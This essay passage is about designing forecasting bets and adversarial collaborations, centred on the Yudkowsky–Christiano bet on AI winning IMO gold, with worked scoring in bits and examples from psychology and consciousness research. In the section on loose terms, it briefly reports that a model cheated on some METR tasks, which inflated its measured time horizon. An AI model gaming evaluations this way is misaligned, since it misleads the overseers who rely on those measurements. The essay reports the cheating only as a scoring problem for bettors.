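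Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought their views fitted the present world well, so they struggled to find near-term predictions on which they differed. When Yudkowsky asked what Christiano's view ruled out before the final years, Christiano said he was mostly making positive predictions, of rising value and investment. He did not know what Yudkowsky's view ruled out either. They discussed at least seven candidates for a bet before the olympiad, and five of them failed quickly.

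| Candidate | Why it did not become a bet |
|---|---|
| Many AI benchmarks rise faster than their past trends within two or three years | Yudkowsky expected that both of them would forecast by extending the trends, and that they would disagree about what counts as a break |
| Fairly good programmers earn $10 million a year | Yudkowsky thought this would point to Christiano's world, but Christiano did not expect it |
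| Somebody spends $10 trillion on training one AI model | Christiano expected this only after people had faced the danger from AI, and assumed that Yudkowsky also expected such spending eventually |
| The world economy doubles within four years, before the world ends | Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended |
| Nvidia, the chip company, loses ground to other companies that profit from AI | Yudkowsky had no counter-prediction |

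The researcher Ajeya Cotra made the first suggestion, in a conversation from the same series as Ngo and Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky listed the next three in a comment on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the post that eventually set the terms of the bet. He chose them because he thought Christiano's view made them likely, which shows how easily people misjudge an opponent. Nvidia's sales have since soared. That counts against Christiano's forecast but does not favour Yudkowsky's view, because Yudkowsky gave no probability.

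The sixth candidate was a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved statement about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-third chance that a proof would arrive before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was above 90%. Those numbers would have made a strong test, but Yudkowsky was confident only that such growth would not come before the end of the world. He was not sure that a proof was even 50% likely before the end of the world. He also worried that growth might reach 7% for reasons unrelated to AI, and that it would be hard to judge whether AI had driven it. Christiano then decided that a machine proof would not surprise him much either.

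The seventh was about machine translation. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever new idea helped more than quadrupling spending on computing power. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Christiano looked up the original results and found a gain of about 10 times on one translation task and 100 times on another, which he accepted as evidence against his view. He still expected smaller gains as the field grew more crowded. He said it would be "a significant strike" against him if Google's AI company DeepMind beat its sister laboratory Google Brain by a factor of ten within a year.

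Yudkowsky tested these terms on an invented case in which DeepMind releases a superb translation system in 2023, with a graph showing that it matched the previous best system using a twelfth of the computing power. But the previous system is a year old, and the new one also uses a second new technique. The two sides could not say whether this result would count, and they realised that companies would probably not publish the figures they needed. The bet went no further. Anyone drafting terms should test them on an invented result, which takes only a few minutes.

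### A dispute about a result that had already arrived

In November 2021, during their search for a bet, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about a result without having agreed in advance how to judge it. A system called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play, while MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, had trained on 200 million. Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to current AI.

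The comparison was misleading because MuZero had also reached a higher standard of play. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated the real gain at about fourfold. Christiano thought earlier years had brought roughly fourfold and twofold gains, so another fourfold gain was not unusual. Holden Karnofsky asked why the argument had not stopped there, and Yudkowsky agreed that it should have, because a fourfold gain over two years is ordinary progress in software. DeepMind then published similar results, which made it look less as if outsiders had overtaken a leading laboratory, and Yudkowsky told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point."

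This was gracious, but nobody can say how large the point was, because neither man had given a probability for a fourfold gain or for DeepMind having similar work under way. Christiano also complained that he should earn some credit whenever a development turned out to be boring, since his view made boring developments more likely. He was right, but nobody could work out how much credit he had earned without advance forecasts.

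### Eight per cent against sixteen

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, and experts mark each written proof out of seven. About the top 8% receive gold medals. A contestant who scored points only from complete solutions needed five of them for gold in seven of the ten contests before 2025, and four in the other three.

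Yudkowsky said he would not be at all surprised if an AI won gold at the mathematical olympiad in 2024. Christiano put the chance at about 1%, and soon afterwards gave less than 4% for gold by the end of 2025. He then went through ten past contests and imagined how a very good theorem-proving program would do. Four looked out of reach, four looked hard but possible, and in two he could picture the program winning gold. He raised his forecast to 8%, while Yudkowsky said at least 16%.

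Most of the bet's rules came from the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition for AI developers. One rule required developers to publish their system's code before the contest. Yudkowsky objected that an AI might be good enough and still fail this condition, and Christiano did not care about it, so they dropped it. This was sensible, because the bet could otherwise have resolved "no" just because a company kept its code secret.

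Christiano asked Yudkowsky to name a higher figure if he had one, so that each of them could earn more credit. Yudkowsky did not, and Christiano treated his forecast as exactly 16%. If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 16/8, or 2, which is one bit for Yudkowsky. If none did, it would be 92/84, or about 1.1, which is 0.13 bits for Christiano, or roughly an eighth of a bit. The formula for expected bits then gives:

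if Yudkowsky's figure is right: 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 = 0.05 bits

if Christiano's figure is right: 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1 = 0.04 bits

A question to which one side gives 80% and the other 20% would provide an expected 1.2 bits of evidence, about 25 times as much as the olympiad bet. A bystander who began at even odds would give Yudkowsky's view a 67% chance of being right if an AI won a gold medal, or Christiano's a 52% chance if none did. The bet was also lopsided, because both men thought a gold medal unlikely. Christiano would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the more unusual opinion. They looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very improbable and Christiano did not, but found nothing clear-cut that would resolve in time.

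Other people gave higher forecasts than either Yudkowsky or Christiano. One commenter said 30%, and a Manifold market stood at 58% until another commenter bet it down to 40%. After the gold medal, the commenter who had said 30% scored 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky, nearly as large a margin as Yudkowsky had over Christiano.

### The updates Christiano wrote down

Before the result, Christiano published how he would react to a gold medal. He would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. He would raise his probability of a "hard", or very rapid, takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also suspect that he was too confident about the future in general.

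The first change multiplies the odds by 2 and the second by about 2.3, so both are close to the single bit that he was offering Yudkowsky. He didn't say how his forecasts would change if there were no gold medal, but this can be calculated from the numbers he gave, because his expected future forecast must equal his present one. Since he gave a gold medal an 8% chance, not seeing one should have lowered his forecast for 2040 from 25% to 23.7%, and his forecast of a hard takeoff from 30% to 28.3%. People who write down their updates in advance should include the uneventful outcome, since it is usually the more likely one.

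Christiano also listed the bet's limits. He had never worked on theorem proving, so he was mostly testing an intuition. The two men were optimistic about similar methods, so the result would be little evidence about the nature of intelligence. It would also be little evidence about extending trends, because theorem proving barely had one. It would not show whether progress is smooth in crowded and profitable fields, since theorem proving was neither. A silver or bronze medal would change nothing, and he thought one of those much more likely than gold.

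This list is hard to reconcile with his plan to raise his forecast of a hard takeoff. His main reason for expecting a slower takeoff was that progress is smooth in crowded and profitable fields, and he had just said that the bet hardly tested this. He might have answered that a surprise in one field makes surprises elsewhere more likely. Yudkowsky did not publish a similar list, so nobody knows what he would have changed if no AI had won.

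A commenter thought that even one bit was far too much. He would give Yudkowsky 1.05 times his former weight after a gold medal, and Christiano 1.005 times his after a "no", because neither man had studied the question for long. This implies that the two theories of takeoff give nearly the same chance of a gold medal, such as 12.3% and 11.7%, and that the rest of the gap between the two men's forecasts is guesswork. Christiano largely agreed, and moved his original claim that Yudkowsky's weight should double if he won to a footnote. He said the bet compared two people who had each thought for a few hours, while the interesting comparison was between their models of the world.

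Both can be right if they keep two scores, one for who forecasts better and one for evidence about takeoff. A gold medal is worth one bit on the first score and less on the second. How much less depends on how far each man derived his probability from his theory of takeoff. They could have settled that in advance by asking each other for the probability of gold *if the other's theory of takeoff is correct*.

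### Terms that came late

For more than three years, the agreement specified little beyond "an AI built before the contest" and the time limits of the Grand Challenge. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. They took days over some of the problems. The next contest could now plausibly decide the bet, and Christiano posted detailed terms on the page of the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Just before the 2025 contest, the market stood at 45%.

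| Term | What Christiano wrote |
|---|---|
| System | Any AI may compete, with proofs in ordinary language or in a formal code that a computer can check. It may draft many proofs but must submit one. |
| Conditions | It has four and a half hours for each day's problems. Its operators may not adjust it after seeing them, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best. |
| Date | Before 15 July 2025, the software must exist, the computers must exist, and somebody must have chosen the settings. |
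| Judge | Christiano decides for himself, and accepts a company's own marking if it looks defensible. |
| Borderline cases | If the marking is seriously in doubt, he settles at his probability that a jury would have given gold. If a system seems to need huge computing power and nobody will say how long it ran, he assumes that it ran over time. |
| Late results | He trusts a result from within a week of the contest unless there is a clear sign of tampering, and becomes more suspicious after that. |

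These are good terms, especially the rule for missing information. Without such a rule, a company could win the bet for Yudkowsky by not disclosing its methods. The default puts the burden on whoever holds the information. Settling at a probability is also better than forcing a yes or no on an unclear case, because a result that is 60% likely to deserve gold earns 60% of the credit.

But the deadline was still in dispute. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability "existing by end of 2025", while Christiano had meant an AI built before the contest. If an AI had first solved the 2025 problems in November, they would have disagreed about who won. Christiano said he would have given the later deadline 10% instead of 8%. With the later deadline, a gold medal was worth log2(16/10), or 0.68 bits, instead of 1, so the vague wording put about a third of the stake in doubt. The market's rules made this worse,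 because the market would pay out if either man said that an AI had succeeded.

Christiano was also a party to the bet, and he wrote most of the rules after the odds had become close to even. He seems to have been scrupulous, and nobody accused him of bending the rules, but a neutral judge would have been better. The rules should also have been written in February 2022, when neither man knew whom a strict time limit would help.

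A rule written in advance can prevent a dispute over the result, as one of Christiano's side claims shows. He had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem of any contest from 2022 to 2025. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, unless problem 3 was on combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) and problem 6 was on algebra, in which case it was problem 3. The rule looked fussy, and a commenter pointed out that problems which are hard for people can be easy for machines. In 2024, problem 3 was on combinatorics and problem 6 was on algebra. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost no student had solved, but not problem 3, so under the written rule it had not solved the hardest problem.

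### The result

The contest took place on 15 and 16 July 2025. Within five days, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Both scored 35 out of 42, exactly the mark needed for gold. The contest's coordinators graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its proofs. Christiano's terms allowed either method of grading. He confirmed that the market should resolve to yes, so Yudkowsky won the bit they had staked.

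The mathematician Terence Tao warned at the time that such results depend heavily on the format. A team of students would do much better if it had several days, or if its leader reworded the questions or submitted only the best of six attempts. It would also look better if it could withdraw without telling anybody. Tao declined to comment on results whose methods the companies had not disclosed beforehand. Christiano's terms covered most of these points but not silent withdrawal, which did not matter for a bet on whether *any* AI could win gold. Hidden failures would matter a great deal in a bet on how reliably AI systems solve such problems.

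Shortly before the contest, Christiano said that public progress in AI mathematics was near the 90th percentile of his expectations. He had thought the most likely route to gold was a traditional theorem prover in a year with convenient problems. The systems that won gold were general language models, which his 2022 updates do not mention. After the bet was settled, one commenter said they had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

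### What Epoch AI expected to learn

Before the contest, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, published its view of what the possible results would mean. It said medals were an unreliable measure, because the score needed for gold depends on how well the students do, and students and machines find different problems hard. It separated the possible results as follows.

| Possible result | Probability | Meaning |
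|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof wins gold | 70% | Perhaps nothing new, since it could grind through the problems by brute force |
| AlphaProof shows creativity | 5% | A new ability |
| A language model solves three problems | 60% | Steady progress in writing proofs |
| A language model finds a creative solution, or solves problem 3 or 6 | 5% | At least a leap in writing proofs, and possibly much more |

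This is better than the bet in one respect, because it defines what several results would mean instead of only two. It also makes explicit that somebody will have to read the solutions.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), published three weeks after the contest, based the conclusion in its title on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. AI systems had already solved a problem rated 30 in another contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. The IMO therefore had five problems that AI could already solve and one far beyond its abilities, with none in between. Only one other IMO since 2000 had contained so many problems rated 25 or below. The models' reliability did impress Epoch AI, since each model had one submission per problem and made no logical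 error in five long proofs.

The analysis is convincing, but it is inconsistent with what Epoch AI said beforehand. Epoch AI had put only a 5% probability on a creative solution or a solution to problem 3 or 6, and had said that solving either problem would "at a minimum" be a leap forward in proof writing. Both models then solved problem 3, and Epoch AI called the result incremental. It had used a problem's position in the exam as a proxy for difficulty, but problem 3, normally one of the two hardest, was fairly easy in 2025. If Epoch AI had instead written "a problem that Chen rates at 35 or more", its prediction would have been consistent with its verdict.

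Epoch AI's verdict is no reason to take back Yudkowsky's bit, because it answers a different question. He and Christiano forecast in early 2022 how far AI would get in three and a half years, while Epoch AI asked how much one contest added to what people knew in June 2025. Much of the surprise had come earlier, with the 2024 results. The easy paper does weaken the case for the bit, though, because with an ordinary problem 3 the models might have solved only four problems, which is not enough for gold in most years.

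### What happens when the terms are loose

In June 2026, METR published a time horizon for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of the tasks. The horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. Suppose two people had bet on whether any model would pass 40 hours by the end of that month. The person who bet against it would win under the first figure but lose under the other two. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

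METR acknowledged the problem and did not regard these figures as robust. It had also said in May that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which excludes two of the three figures. Bettors can avoid this problem by choosing a scoring rule that suits their dispute. If they disagree about how much work an employer could hand over to AI, a run in which the model cheated is a failure, because the employer did not get the work. If the dispute is about what a model can do when it tries, they might discard those runs and repeat them with the loophole closed. They should also agree that a figure beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure does not settle the bet.

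Judging results by eye causes a different problem. In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to follow complicated descriptions by June 2025. They chose five descriptions, such as a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, in pixel art style. Alexander would win if a model got at least three exactly right, with ten tries at each.

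That September, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory with pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen did not draw people at the time, so the pictures showed robots. Vitor and many other readers disputed that the scenes were exactly right, and Alexander withdrew his claim. He announced the final settlement only in 2025, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, after newer models had drawn the scenes properly. Replacing people with robots was arguably fair, since the bet was about combining the parts of a scene, not drawing faces, but the terms did not mention it. A panel of three strangers who saw only the descriptions and the pictures could have settled the matter in an afternoon.

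Even an exact score can mislead if the benchmark contains mistakes. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, examined 138 that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, so a programmer who solved all 500 problems correctly might score only about 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflates their scores. For someone who bet that no model would pass 90%, the faulty tests improved the odds of winning, while the models' exposure to the problems reduced them.

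FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, had a similar fault. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A bet made in 2025 on "the FrontierMath score" could then be settled using either version. The terms should specify which version counts and what happens if the benchmark's owner withdraws it. Cancelling the bet is a reasonable default, provided both sides agree to it before they know whom it will help.

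### Staking money on the end of the world

The olympiad bet was for credit, not money. Money can make people more careful about their numbers, but someone who expects AI to kill everybody has nothing to gain from an ordinary bet, because she could not collect her winnings if she were right.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had this problem when discussing a bet on the four-year doubling of the world economy. Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky could win the bet when the end looked near, for instance if the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He found this unsatisfying because the conditions were arbitrary and Yudkowsky would collect the money just before it stopped mattering.

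The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky had found a better arrangement in 2017, which Caplan described in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid $100 immediately. If AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation. This gives Yudkowsky the money while he can still use it, and Caplan is owed money only if the world survives for him to collect it. Under the terms, the world has not ended if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth.

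The odds look as though Yudkowsky must think the end at least 50% likely, but that is true only if money now is worth no more to him than the same amount in 2030. Doubling $100 over 13 years is the same as paying interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. If he could earn 2% above inflation in the meantime, the deal breaks even for him at a probability of 35%. If he could earn 5.5%, it breaks even at zero, and the bet is just a loan. To take interest into account, two people can set the repayment as follows:

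repayment = payment now × (1 + r)^T / (1 − p)

Here r is the yearly interest rate above inflation, T is the number of years, and p is a probability of catastrophe between their two forecasts. For $100 over five years, with interest at 2% and p at 20%, the repayment is $138. The opponent also has to trust the proponent to save the money, since someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for 2030. The two sides could ask a third party to guarantee the repayment, or keep the stakes small, as Caplan and Yudkowsky did.

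The arrangement is a weak test, whatever the payment schedule. If one person gives a 50% chance of catastrophe by the deadline and the other gives 1%, survival provides only about one bit of evidence for the second person's view, and only on the last day. A catastrophe would support the first person's view, but nobody would be left to assess it. Two people who want to learn something sooner can use the same advance payment to bet on an earlier event about which they disagree, with a deadline that both expect to live to see.

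## What the losing side can still say, and how joint experiments limit it

Clear terms settle whether a prediction failed, but not why. Suppose Barnett and his coauthors forecast how a model will behave after training on published data, and the model does something else. They can say that they were wrong about training, or that the data contained mistakes, the researchers stopped the training too early, or the test situations confused the model. Any of these might be true, and the result alone doesn't show which.

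The physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it from physics to all knowledge. A theory implies a prediction only when combined with auxiliary assumptions. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one assumption is false, but we cannot determine which by logic alone. Gershman (2019) describes the difficulty as one of assigning credit and blame between a central hypothesis and its auxiliaries.

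### How much blame an assumption can take

Suppose that a theory gives a result a 90% chance and its rival gives it 10%, provided that a certain assumption holds. If the assumption is false, the experiment is uninformative and both give the result 50%. Write a for the probability that the assumption holds. Then:

P(result | theory) = 0.9a + 0.5(1 − a) = 0.5 + 0.4a

P(result | rival) = 0.1a + 0.5(1 − a) = 0.5 − 0.4a

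The likelihood ratio for the predicted result is its probability if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. Because these two probabilities add up to one, a failed prediction counts against the theory by the same factor as a successful one counts for it.

| Probability of the assumption beforehand | Likelihood ratio | After a failed prediction, for someone sure of the theory | After a failed prediction, for someone sure of the rival |
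|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| 95% | 7.3 | 79% | 97% |
| 80% | 4.6 | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 2.3 | 17% | 64% |

In the third row, a believer in the theory who thought the assumption 80% likely now thinks it 44% likely (0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5)). Someone who believes the rival theory becomes *more* confident in the assumption, because the experiment came out as he expected. Their confidence moves in opposite directions without either making a mistake, which is why arguments after an experiment so often turn to the equipment, as they did over the overheated mirror at Sobral.

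Few people are completely sure of a theory. If someone is 90% sure of a theory and 80% sure of the assumption behind its prediction, and the prediction fails, her confidence will fall to 66% in the theory and 59% in the assumption. Had she been certain of the assumption, her confidence in the theory would have fallen to 50%. She can therefore blame the assumption for some of the failure, but not all of it.

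The losing side can more easily dispute the result when the prediction depends on many assumptions. If it depends on five independent assumptions, each 90% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. If the experiment is uninformative whenever any of them fails, the ratio drops from 9 to 2.8.

### Rescue and evasion

Blaming an assumption is sometimes the right response. By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory of gravity implied. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers had found all the planets. He calculated where another planet would have to be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position in 1846.

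Mercury's orbit also did not match the predictions of Newton's theory, and Le Verrier again proposed an extra planet to explain the discrepancy. He called it Vulcan, and several astronomers reported seeing it. According to Gershman, Le Verrier died convinced that it existed, but Einstein's general relativity later accounted for Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such repairs. He thought scientists protect a *hard core* of central claims with a *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses, and may reasonably change the belt when a prediction fails. The change is *progressive* if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true, and *degenerating* if it only explains away the failure. Neptune and Vulcan both led to new predictions, so neither was an evasion when Le Verrier proposed it, although only Neptune existed. Lakatos did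 not say how long a theory's defenders may keep looking for evidence that a repair is right, so two people with a dispute to settle should set a deadline themselves.

A commenter on Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversation gave an example from thermodynamics, which limits the share of heat that an engine can turn into work. For an engine running between 500 and 300 kelvin, this Carnot limit is 1 − 300/500, or 40%. He said that if somebody showed him an engine that seemed to beat the limit, he would conclude that it was drawing on an energy source he had not seen, rather than that thermodynamics was wrong. He added that enough such engines could persuade him otherwise, as could a different theory that explained both the new engines and the old observations.

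His explanation is easy to check, though it may sound like a refusal to lose. Inspectors can seal the engine, measure everything that goes in and run it until any hidden battery would be flat. If he puts the chance that they will find a hidden source at 90% and the inventor puts it at 10%, a search that finds nothing favors the inventor by nine to one. Wentworth, who had argued the same way about his wasteful bacteria, said that such fallback predictions are common. A theory's defenders expect most failures to come from some faulty minor assumption, and they expect to find it when they look.

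Another commenter pointed out that a correct theory can still be the wrong one for the case at hand, as addition is for quantities that do not add up, a problem that Carnot's limit does not raise. In an AI dispute, "this theory applies to the systems we tested" is usually the least probable assumption, and it is harder to check for an AI system than for an engine. Someone who intends to fall back on this assumption should say beforehand which observable features of a system would make the theory apply to it. Otherwise, they can decide after the test that the theory applies only to the systems that behaved as it predicted.

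### What to write down before the experiment

A good way to list the assumptions is to ask each side to imagine that its prediction has failed and say what it would blame. Each side then gives a probability that each assumption holds, so both can calculate how informative the result will be. An excuse raised only after the result deserves less weight than one on the list, but it still deserves some, since experiments sometimes go wrong in ways nobody foresaw.

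The other side may reject some of the assumptions. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science whom Cowan (2020) quotes, thought that rival camps in science never grant each other everything they need to make their case. If one side is going to reject an assumption, it is better to find out before paying for the test.

Control conditions test the assumptions separately. To check that a model understood its instructions, for example, the researchers can include an easy task that it should pass if it did. Suppose a model passes this control 95% of the time if it understood the instructions and 10% of the time if it did not. If the assumption had an 80% probability beforehand, a pass raises that to 97% and raises the likelihood ratio of the main experiment from 4.6 to about 8. A fail lowers the ratio to about 1.3, in which case the two sides should fix the instructions before anyone looks at the main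 result.

Each side signs a statement of what every possible result would mean, including an unclear one. The statement should give the signer's new probability for the disputed forecast, as Christiano's did for an olympiad gold medal. Signers can still change their minds about the experiment later, but the statement makes the change visible.

### Goals and bank tellers

Psychologists were using most of these precautions by the 1980s. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had published conflicting results on whether people work harder towards a goal when they have helped to set it. Latham thought participation made little difference, while Erez thought it mattered a good deal. They brought in Edwin Locke as a mediator and designed four experiments together, which the three reported in 1988. According to SIOP, the American professional society for psychologists who study work, Latham and Erez each first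 reviewed the other's studies systematically.

The experiments showed that much of the conflict came from how the researchers had given people their goals. In Erez's studies the experimenter had only stated the goal, while in Latham's the experimenter had also explained the reasons for it. Both sets of earlier results were sound, but the two researchers had generalised from different procedures without realising that their conclusions depended on them.

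Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman thought they had invented the method of joint experiments when they published *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). Locke wrote to correct them, and an *Erratum* (2001) conceded that the method, "though good, is not new". Kahneman, a psychologist, had adopted it because he disliked the usual exchange of critiques and replies, in which "hardly anyone ever admits an error", as American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* quotes him.

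His dispute with Ralph Hertwig was about a well-known mistake. After reading a description of Linda, a politically active woman, many people judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig claimed that the mistake disappears if the question is about frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. Where the mistake remained, he attributed it to the word "and", because "bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone who belongs to either group, as in "friends and relatives".

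Hertwig proposed two clearer phrases, "bank tellers who are feminists" and "bank tellers and are feminists". Kahneman agreed with his prediction for "who are" but not for "and are", so only the second phrase could separate their views. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter. Mellers and colleagues found that asking about frequencies did not by itself remove the mistake with any of the phrases. The mistake disappeared with Hertwig's phrases once they removed the filler statements about Linda that surrounded the two important ones. Each man could point to a result that supported his view, and they published different interpretations.

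Their protocol deals with this possibility better than their experiment did. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Adversarial collaboration*, the opponents discuss beforehand what each result would mean, and a neutral arbiter settles disputes along the way. They also accept from the start that the first study will probably be inconclusive, and each side may propose a further experiment after seeing the results. Someone who blames the filler items therefore has to test that explanation by predicting what will happen without them.

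Other researchers can keep testing a disputed question after the original opponents stop. In 2021, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study with 1,032 people. The description of Linda produced the mistake again, and the researchers found no support for Hertwig's explanation of it. But a second description, of a man called James, did not produce the mistake. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

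### Two theories of consciousness

The most ambitious joint experiment so far compared two theories of how the brain produces consciousness. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network, in which the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain is especially important. In *integrated information theory*, consciousness is a network's power to influence itself, and supporters expect to find the right kind of network mainly at the back of the cortex.

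Both theories have a mathematical or computational core that is hard to test directly, so the experiment tested their claims about the brain. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that a theorist could therefore respond to a bad result by changing the claim about the brain and keeping the core.

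Before the experiment, the theories' leading proponents agreed on the predictions, the pass and fail criteria, and how the results would be interpreted. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants watched for particular targets in a series of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The team used brain scans for 120 participants, magnetic sensors outside the head for 102, and electrodes inside the skull for 34 epilepsy patients. For the scans and magnetic sensors, the team developed the analysis on a third of the participants and tested the predictions on the rest.

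| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | In the prefrontal cortex as well as further back | Best at the back, with nothing gained by adding the front | Both regions revealed the kind of picture; only the back clearly revealed which way it faced |
| How long does the activity last? | A burst at the front when the picture appears and another when it vanishes | As long as the person sees the picture | The second burst was missing; activity at the back did last, but information about direction faded after half a second |
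| Which regions synchronise? | The front with areas that specialise in faces or objects, briefly | Those areas with the early visual areas, throughout | The agreed measure supported neither |

The missing second burst was the worst result for the workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pattern. The same analysis found the pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the theory's defenders cannot easily claim that the method was too weak to detect it. The recordings from visual areas, which the team had made anyway, served as a control.

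The Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) protocol, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, made the second burst conditional on the person consciously noticing the picture vanish, so the theory's supporters can still argue that participants didn't notice. A separate memory experiment confirmed that people had been conscious of the pictures, but that is not quite the same as noticing them vanish. Ferrante and colleagues consider the change to a blank screen an obvious change in experience, and they are probably right. Asking some participants to press a button when the picture vanished would have settled whether they noticed. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that the theory's supporters have since published their own reading of the data.

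For integrated information theory, the worst result was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. Its supporters admitted that the prediction had failed but offered several explanations. Only 12 electrodes had been in the early visual areas, against 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The team had also relaxed an agreed rule about which electrodes to include, though Ferrante and colleagues report that a stricter selection gave similar results. The supporters also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted.

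Of these explanations, the shortage of electrodes is a reasonable one, because it implies that denser recordings will show the synchrony. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests of both theories in monkeys and mice, where such recordings are possible. The appeal to lower frequencies is weaker, because the theory's supporters made it after seeing some synchrony there in the same data. That synchrony was also brief, while the theory requires it to last as long as the experience. The relaxed rule mostly shows that both sides should sign every departure from the plan before anyone knows the result.

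Some predictions also mattered more to one theory than to the other, which a simple count of passes and fails would miss. The protocol called integrated information theory's claim about the back of the brain an "auxiliary" prediction, and the theory's supporters did not regard the first row of the table as critical, while the workspace theory had to pass it.

Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Some critics doubt that the project was worth the effort. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out that there are more than two dozen theories, each such project takes years and compares only a few of them, and theorists can revise their theories afterwards. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* rejects the idea that joint experiments are crucial experiments in Bacon's sense and recommends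 judging them by standards based on Lakatos. That seems right, but because of the agreement, nobody now disputes that integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony. The remaining question, which researchers can answer, is whether more electrodes would have found it.

### Do the participants change their minds?

Kahneman's own experience made him pessimistic. In a lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, he said, "People don't change their minds." But *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed 29 scholars from 13 projects, and ten reported a change in beliefs, seven reported none, and twelve said that it was complicated. One said that people "just open [their minds] a little wider".

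None of the survey's 29 respondents said that the results had favoured their opponent more than themselves, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. Its authors knew of no collaboration in which one side had openly admitted a thorough defeat. Perhaps the results did not justify one, as an arbiter of several projects thought they usually showed that both sides had been exaggerating. But if the respondents were judging without bias, at least a few should have thought that the other side came out ahead.

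Most participants rated the work better than their other research, and nobody rated it worse. Twenty-seven would do it again, though nine of them would do so only under the right conditions. Participants recommended using a neutral arbiter, agreeing in writing to publish whatever the outcome, and involving junior colleagues with less invested in either theory. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which condition was which.

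These answers come only from people who had published or nearly published their collaborations. Nobody who had abandoned one replied. Scholars who suspect that their theory is weak may also never agree to start one. The survey's authors suggest recruiting less prominent supporters of a theory when its leaders refuse.

### Scoring without a knockout

If theorists rarely concede, a method that depends on refuting somebody will disappoint. Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, argue that too much concern with falsification has held adversarial collaboration back in neuroscience. They propose turning each theory into a statistical model that gives a probability to every possible result. After each experiment, the researchers compare how probable each model made the actual data and add the score to a running total,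 so an experiment can be useful without being decisive.

This also means that a theory gains less from a success when it relies on an uncertain auxiliary assumption. In the earlier example, a theory gains 3.2 bits on its rival when the predicted result occurs if its assumption is certain, but only 1.2 bits if the assumption has a 50% chance of being true. With the uncertain assumption, the theory also loses less when the prediction fails, but its supporters can no longer claim full credit for a success while accepting only half the blame for a failure.

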